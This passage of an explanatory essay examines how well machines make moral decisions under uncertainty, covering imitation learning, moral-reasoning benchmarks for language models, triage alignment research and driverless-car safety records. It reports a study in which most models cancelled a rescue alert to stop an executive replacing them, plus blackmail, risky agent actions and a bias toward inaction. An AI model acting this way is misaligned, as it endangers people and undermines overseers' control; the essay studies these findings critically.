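This is close to apprenticeship and case review, and in early tests the robot learned its duties and acted on them. The tests show that the robot can learn from moral corrections, but because the judge was a set of written rules, they don't show whether human judges would give consistent ones. Dargasz also lists as a weakness that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, which matters when the robot can't tell whether the shape in the water is a person.

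A simulator contains only what its builders thought of. Uber's engineers gave their software no explicit goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and a team that overlooked such pedestrians might easily build a simulated city where everyone uses crosswalks. Plaut and his co-authors argue that sufficiently general machines will inevitably encounter new situations after deployment, and that machines often behave unpredictably in such situations.

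The other common method is to copy people. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so their driving contains almost no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau had to add artificially shifted camera images, paired with the steering that would correct the error. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how mistakes can multiply when a machine copies an expert. A copy that errs on one step in 1,000 in the expert's situations would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps if it stayed in those situations. But its first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow, so in the worst case it averages about ten.

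Imitation also misses dangers that experts avoid without noticing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may never take some fatal sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it. A person watching a machine, ready to switch it off, may therefore give less protection than their own safe record suggests.

People also fail in unfamiliar situations, but some apply what they know surprisingly well. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner less than 3,000 feet above New York. The airline's checklist for that failure was meant for aircraft above 20,000 feet. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. One success is weak evidence, and the pilots had spent decades learning how aircraft glide and descend. Still, like the lieutenant in the burning house, they recognised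 at once that the usual procedure didn't fit. A machine needs a reliable way to detect when its usual procedure doesn't fit, so that it can ask for help or abstain.

### One lesson and one error

When a surgeon learns something from a death, her colleagues benefit only if they hear about it, believe her and remember it, whereas a company can copy a lesson into every self-driving car it runs, including new ones. Widely used systems also encounter rare events far more often than any one person does. A doctor who hears of one missed bleed in 20 years can hardly learn from it, but a program used in 1,000 emergency departments would miss several a week at the same rate, and a hospital network that followed up on its patients could find the pattern within months.

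But copies also share their mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a triage nurse with a 1% chance of misunderstanding the signs of some rare illness. About ten of the nurses will get them wrong, and a colleague who trained elsewhere may correct them. If the hospitals instead all use one program with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that none of them has the problem and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of hospitals with the problem is the same, but a second copy of the program can't correct the first because it makes the same mistake.

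Companies can limit the damage by releasing an update gradually. Suppose an update has a flaw that kills someone once in 10,000 trips, the fleet makes 50,000 trips a day, and engineers need two weeks after the first death to find the flaw and withdraw the update. If every car has the update, about 70 people die in those two weeks. If only 1% of cars have it, the first death comes after 20 days on average, and fewer than two people are likely to die in all. Delay can also kill, as it can when a surgeon waits for a test result. If the update were sound and would save five lives a day across the fleet, holding it back from the other 99% of cars for 20 days would mean about 99 more deaths.

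Human professions can also share errors, through textbooks and official advice. For decades many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and each doctor saw almost all of the babies survive. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a proper review of the evidence available by 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

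Correcting a shared human error means persuading thousands of people, while a company can change its software overnight. But retraining a network on new cases can make it worse at old ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A nurse who learns the signs of a new illness doesn't usually forget what a stroke looks like. Engineers who retrain a fleet of cars to stop for school buses have to check that the cars still stop for ambulances, because the update would spread any new failure to the whole fleet at once.

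## What tests and records of present systems show

Everyone agrees that a car should stop for ambulances, so engineers can test whether a retrained car still does. Moral competence is harder to test, because people disagree about the right answer to many moral problems, and a system can give a good answer for irrelevant reasons. Most of the research is on language models, which can at least explain their answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of these models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025. In nearly all of them, the model read a case in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

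### Finding what matters in a written case

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five skills and tested six models on them: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek V3. The models and 22 lay people answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from machines.

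The published cases may have been in the models' training data, so a second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and, according to an earlier version of the paper, deliberately included irrelevant detail. Twelve professional philosophers also took part. The table lists the models whose answers differed from lay people's by more than chance would explain.

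| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the features that matter | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Explaining why they matter | Better: GPT-4o | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | No difference |
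| Noticing missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The differences were modest. GPT-4o would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay person's answer at finding what mattered in the published cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% in the new cases. For each case, the researchers compared the best of several lay answers with each model's first answer, so the lay answers were better than typical ones.

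The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any skill. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday situations. But the people comparing the answers were not philosophers, and they may have preferred a clear or familiar style to a more careful analysis. This preference may also have affected the models' scores.

The result on missing information is encouraging but limited, because the questionnaire asked everyone what else it would be useful to know. It tested whether a model could list good questions when asked, whereas a triage nurse has to realise without a prompt that she doesn't know, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners.

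Lazar, who worked on the study, now thinks 12 cases were too few. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 cases and tested eight newer models on them: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated conversation. A program scored how close the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

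Models' lists of features for the plain and cluttered versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.61 for unrelated cases. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed but seemed to make little difference to their content. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored around 0.61 or lower in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

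An average similarity score may not detect the failures that matter most in life-and-death decisions. Suppose a model lists ten relevant facts about a planned air strike, but when the report contains more clutter, it omits the fact that a family lives upstairs. If the other nine facts match at 0.9 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.6, the average is 0.87. That is higher than any of the eight models' averages, although the model has overlooked the fact that could make the strike wrong. The researchers warn that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable.

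Shaw and colleagues got a less reassuring result. Irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases, according to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). The two findings could both be right, because a model might list the same considerations as before but weigh them differently. Shaw and colleagues also caution, in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on context.

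### What a score of 70% means

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 cases. In some cases the model advises a person, and in others it has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, so an answer gains marks for identifying an important consideration and loses them for recommending something harmful. A language model marks the answers. The best models scored about 60–70%, and their scores on mathematics and science tests did not predict how well they did.

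Zhu and Lazar dispute the pessimistic reading of these scores. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing the marking criteria. On 100 cases, the criteria written by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included, although the same models' analyses of those cases had scored only 68–72%. The models could apparently recognise many considerations that they had left out of their analyses.

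Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The complaint about the criteria may be fair, but the revised test is also easier. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0% on it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2%. Small models may reason about these dilemmas almost as well as much larger ones, but it seems at least as likely that the new criteria no longer separate very good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Another weakness is that GPT-5.4 rewrote criteria that the researchers then used to mark GPT-5.4 itself.

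Lazar objects that a score of 60% or 70% means little without a human score for comparison. The benchmark contains a rough one. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, experts wrote analyses of 30 cases, of about 500 words each. Those meant to be high quality averaged 53% when they argued for one conclusion and 55% when they argued for the other. The models scored higher, but a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and the experts had little space.

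Zhu and Lazar counted the criteria that appeared only in the models' lists or only in the philosophers' lists. The models' extra criteria included 371 about distinguishing facts from assumptions, compared with 55 among the philosophers'. This distinction is important for decisions with missing facts, and models can evidently state that good judgement requires it. The counts are weaker evidence that models observe the distinction when they have to decide something.

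Lazar's group has also tested whether models' judgements are consistent. It wrote 100 series of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last, and had models choose between these and a fixed set of alternatives. A consistent model should choose a stronger statement at least as often as a weaker one. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for GLM 4.5 Base, which hasn't been trained to be an assistant. A driverless car with the same inconsistency might brake for a shape with a 10% chance of being a person, but not for one with a 20% chance. But Lazar stresses that these forced choices between statements aren't meant to predict what a model would do.

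### Who gets the kidney

Some tests more closely resemble decisions about who lives. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) described two patients to nine models and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the simplest version, the descriptions gave only each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Earlier studies had given people the same choices.

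Models and people nearly always chose the same patient when that patient had the advantage in every respect, but they differed more when each patient had some advantages. People generally favoured younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health.

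Each model's repeated choices also varied much less than choices varied from person to person. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of choices by the models in that comparison. This isn't obviously a fault, since a hospital should give the same answer to two patients in the same position. Asking one model 60 times is also more like asking one doctor 60 times than asking 60 doctors. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital might consult a single system repeatedly, so a firm answer could hide disagreement among reasonable people.

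The researchers then let the models flip a coin. People used this option in most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models. The models still rarely declined to decide when the researchers tried other wordings, including "I need more information".

Asking for more information would have been sensible. A transplant doctor who knew only two patients' ages, drinking habits and dependants would want to know how well the kidney matched each of them, which could easily change the choice. But the models had no records and no one to ask, and they may have treated the test as an exercise in which the descriptions were complete. The test therefore shows that the models tend to choose a patient even when declining to choose is a listed option. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do with access to a hospital's files.

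Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach indecision by training four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The models became up to 20 percentage points better at predicting what people would choose, and they began to flip coins. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A hospital that checked only how often its system hesitated would see a great improvement and could easily mistake it for competence.

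The models in this study all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might ask more questions. The 1,000-case test included newer models, but it doesn't settle this because they only had to list what mattered, not decide whether they knew enough.

### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this bias is stronger in language models. It compared models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. A second study with 490 participants found the same thing.

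The study also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question was. People in the study did not show this tendency. Such a model may say no when asked whether the car on the night road should brake, and also say no when asked whether it should drive on without braking. The two answers recommend opposite actions in the same situation. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both patterns appeared across different models and ways of asking the question.

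The preference for inaction could come partly from training. In a later experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and the results suggested that this training largely caused the biases. Developers have good reasons to make an assistant reluctant to recommend drastic steps to strangers, but that reluctance can be dangerous in an emergency because people may also die if no one acts.

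The study can't show that the models were wrong in any particular dilemma, since many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die. The dependence on wording is harder to defend, because no moral theory implies that the right act changes when the question is phrased in the negative. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

### Triage when experts disagree

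In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme for decisions with no agreed right answer. It focuses on medical triage by small military units and in disasters with many casualties. Suppose a medic must choose which of two wounded people to treat first, and the one with slightly worse injuries set off the explosion that hurt them both. Experienced medics may disagree about whether that should affect the choice, so researchers can't mark an algorithm's decision against an answer key.

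The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a chosen decision-maker. Researchers use the person's choices in a series of scenarios to estimate attributes such as willingness to take risks or the weight the person gives to what patients deserve. They then give an algorithm scenarios of the same type and assign it a higher alignment score the closer its choices are to the person's profile. The programme also studies whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would.

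In an early study, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues found that written instructions could steer language models' choices in triage scenarios. They wrote 62 scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing care for a patient already under treatment, moral desert, and doing the most good overall. They tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, now several generations old. Each instruction described the attribute the model should display, and the researchers counted how often the model made the choice that a person with that attribute would make. The match improved when they sampled several answers and counted answers given under the opposite instruction as evidence against a choice.

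This is useful if a hospital or an army has already decided whose judgement it wants to follow. It also shows where medics disagree, because two algorithms that follow different medics will give different answers to the same case. But a high alignment score doesn't mean the medic was right, and a perfectly aligned algorithm will repeat her mistakes, such as giving too little weight to pain.

The same model will favour the innocent patient under one instruction and ignore innocence under another. It must in some sense be able to tell which option fits each instruction, which is part of what competence requires. But it has shown no commitment of its own to either approach, and changing the instruction could end its alignment with one medic. The scenarios also describe the patients in words, so they don't test whether a model could find out how badly someone is hurt.

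### What developers tell their models

Developers have written general instructions for situations where a model knows little and could do lasting damage. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for "special caution about potentially destructive actions", since stopping to ask a person is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. It also says Claude should be unusually careful when the stakes are high, because it often can't check whom it is dealing with or see the wider situation.

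OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 have a section called "Control and communicate side effects", under which models should limit the unintended effects of their actions and consult the user before causing serious ones. Under another section, models should weigh the trouble of asking a question against the harm a wrong assumption could do. Both companies' advice informally applies the idea that waiting has value. Neither document gives a figure for how much delay a possible death would justify.

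In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tested how language models act on incomplete requests. They gave models simulated tools for tasks such as moving money or controlling devices, and requests that left out something important. A careful assistant would have asked or checked before acting. Even the safest system tested took a risky action in about 24% of the 144 cases, according to an automatic judge. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems, but the design is good because it lets models act in situations where the missing information creates the danger.

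Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several developers, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them control of a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. In a related scenario about blackmail, an explicit instruction not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

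Anthropic described the rescue scenario as extremely contrived, and some models may have identified it as a likely test. The scenario also gave the models the relevant facts, so it provides little evidence about judgement under uncertainty. It shows that some models will cancel a rescue that would prevent them from achieving their goal, which a written moral analysis might not reveal.

Both experiments came before the 2026 constitution, so they can't establish whether models trained on it comply with it. A more direct test would hide a fact that affects the right choice and let the model ask for it, but only with a delay. Testers could then vary how harmful the delay would be and whether the act could be undone. A competent model should ask more often before an irreversible act, and less often when a patient might die during the wait. A model that asked equally often in every version might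 be cautious out of habit, and would do badly in an emergency department.

### How many miles without a death

Driverless cars provide a different kind of evidence, because they have made real decisions on public roads for years. But their safety is hard to compare with that of human drivers, who kill someone very rarely per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock examined this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, using the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

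If a fleet kills people at a rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate of no more than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with a higher death rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. For any maximum death rate per mile, the distance required is about three divided by that rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

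Waymo has published the most extensive driverless record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which were not peer reviewed, cover 127 million miles up to September 2025.

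The table shows how much a record of each length could establish about deaths if nobody had died.

| Miles without a death | Chance that a fleet with the average human rate would do as well | Highest death rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 54% | 5.3 per 100 million miles |
| 127 million | 25% | 2.4 per 100 million miles |
| 275 million | 5% | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

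A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would therefore have a better than even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. A record of that length without a death couldn't rule out a death rate nearly five times the human one. The human average is also an imperfect standard, because it includes fast rural roads, where many deaths occur. If the human rate on comparable city streets were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher.

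Waymo's real record includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo car can't reasonably be blamed for standing still. But leaving such deaths out of the fleet's total while counting them in the total for human drivers would bias the comparison in the fleet's favour.

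The evidence that driverless cars cause fewer injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, because injuries are common enough to count. The cars probably cause fewer deaths too, since many of the same crashes cause both. This inference could be wrong if driverless cars avoided ordinary collisions but occasionally made a deadly mistake that people hardly ever make. A safety record also needs to include enough miles on the current software. If a car has driven 100 million miles with one version and a million with the next, only the old version has a long record.

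John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made a further 10% less severe. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, such as speeding and running red lights, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human drivers caused all the original crashes.

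Crash totals can leave out how a system fails. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The taxi then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

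The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without finding out more. The car had stopped, so it could have checked again with almost no downside. Cruise recalled its fleet and fixed this error by changing how the cars respond after a collision, but the fix doesn't show whether the cars would recognise another situation in which they had lost track of a person.
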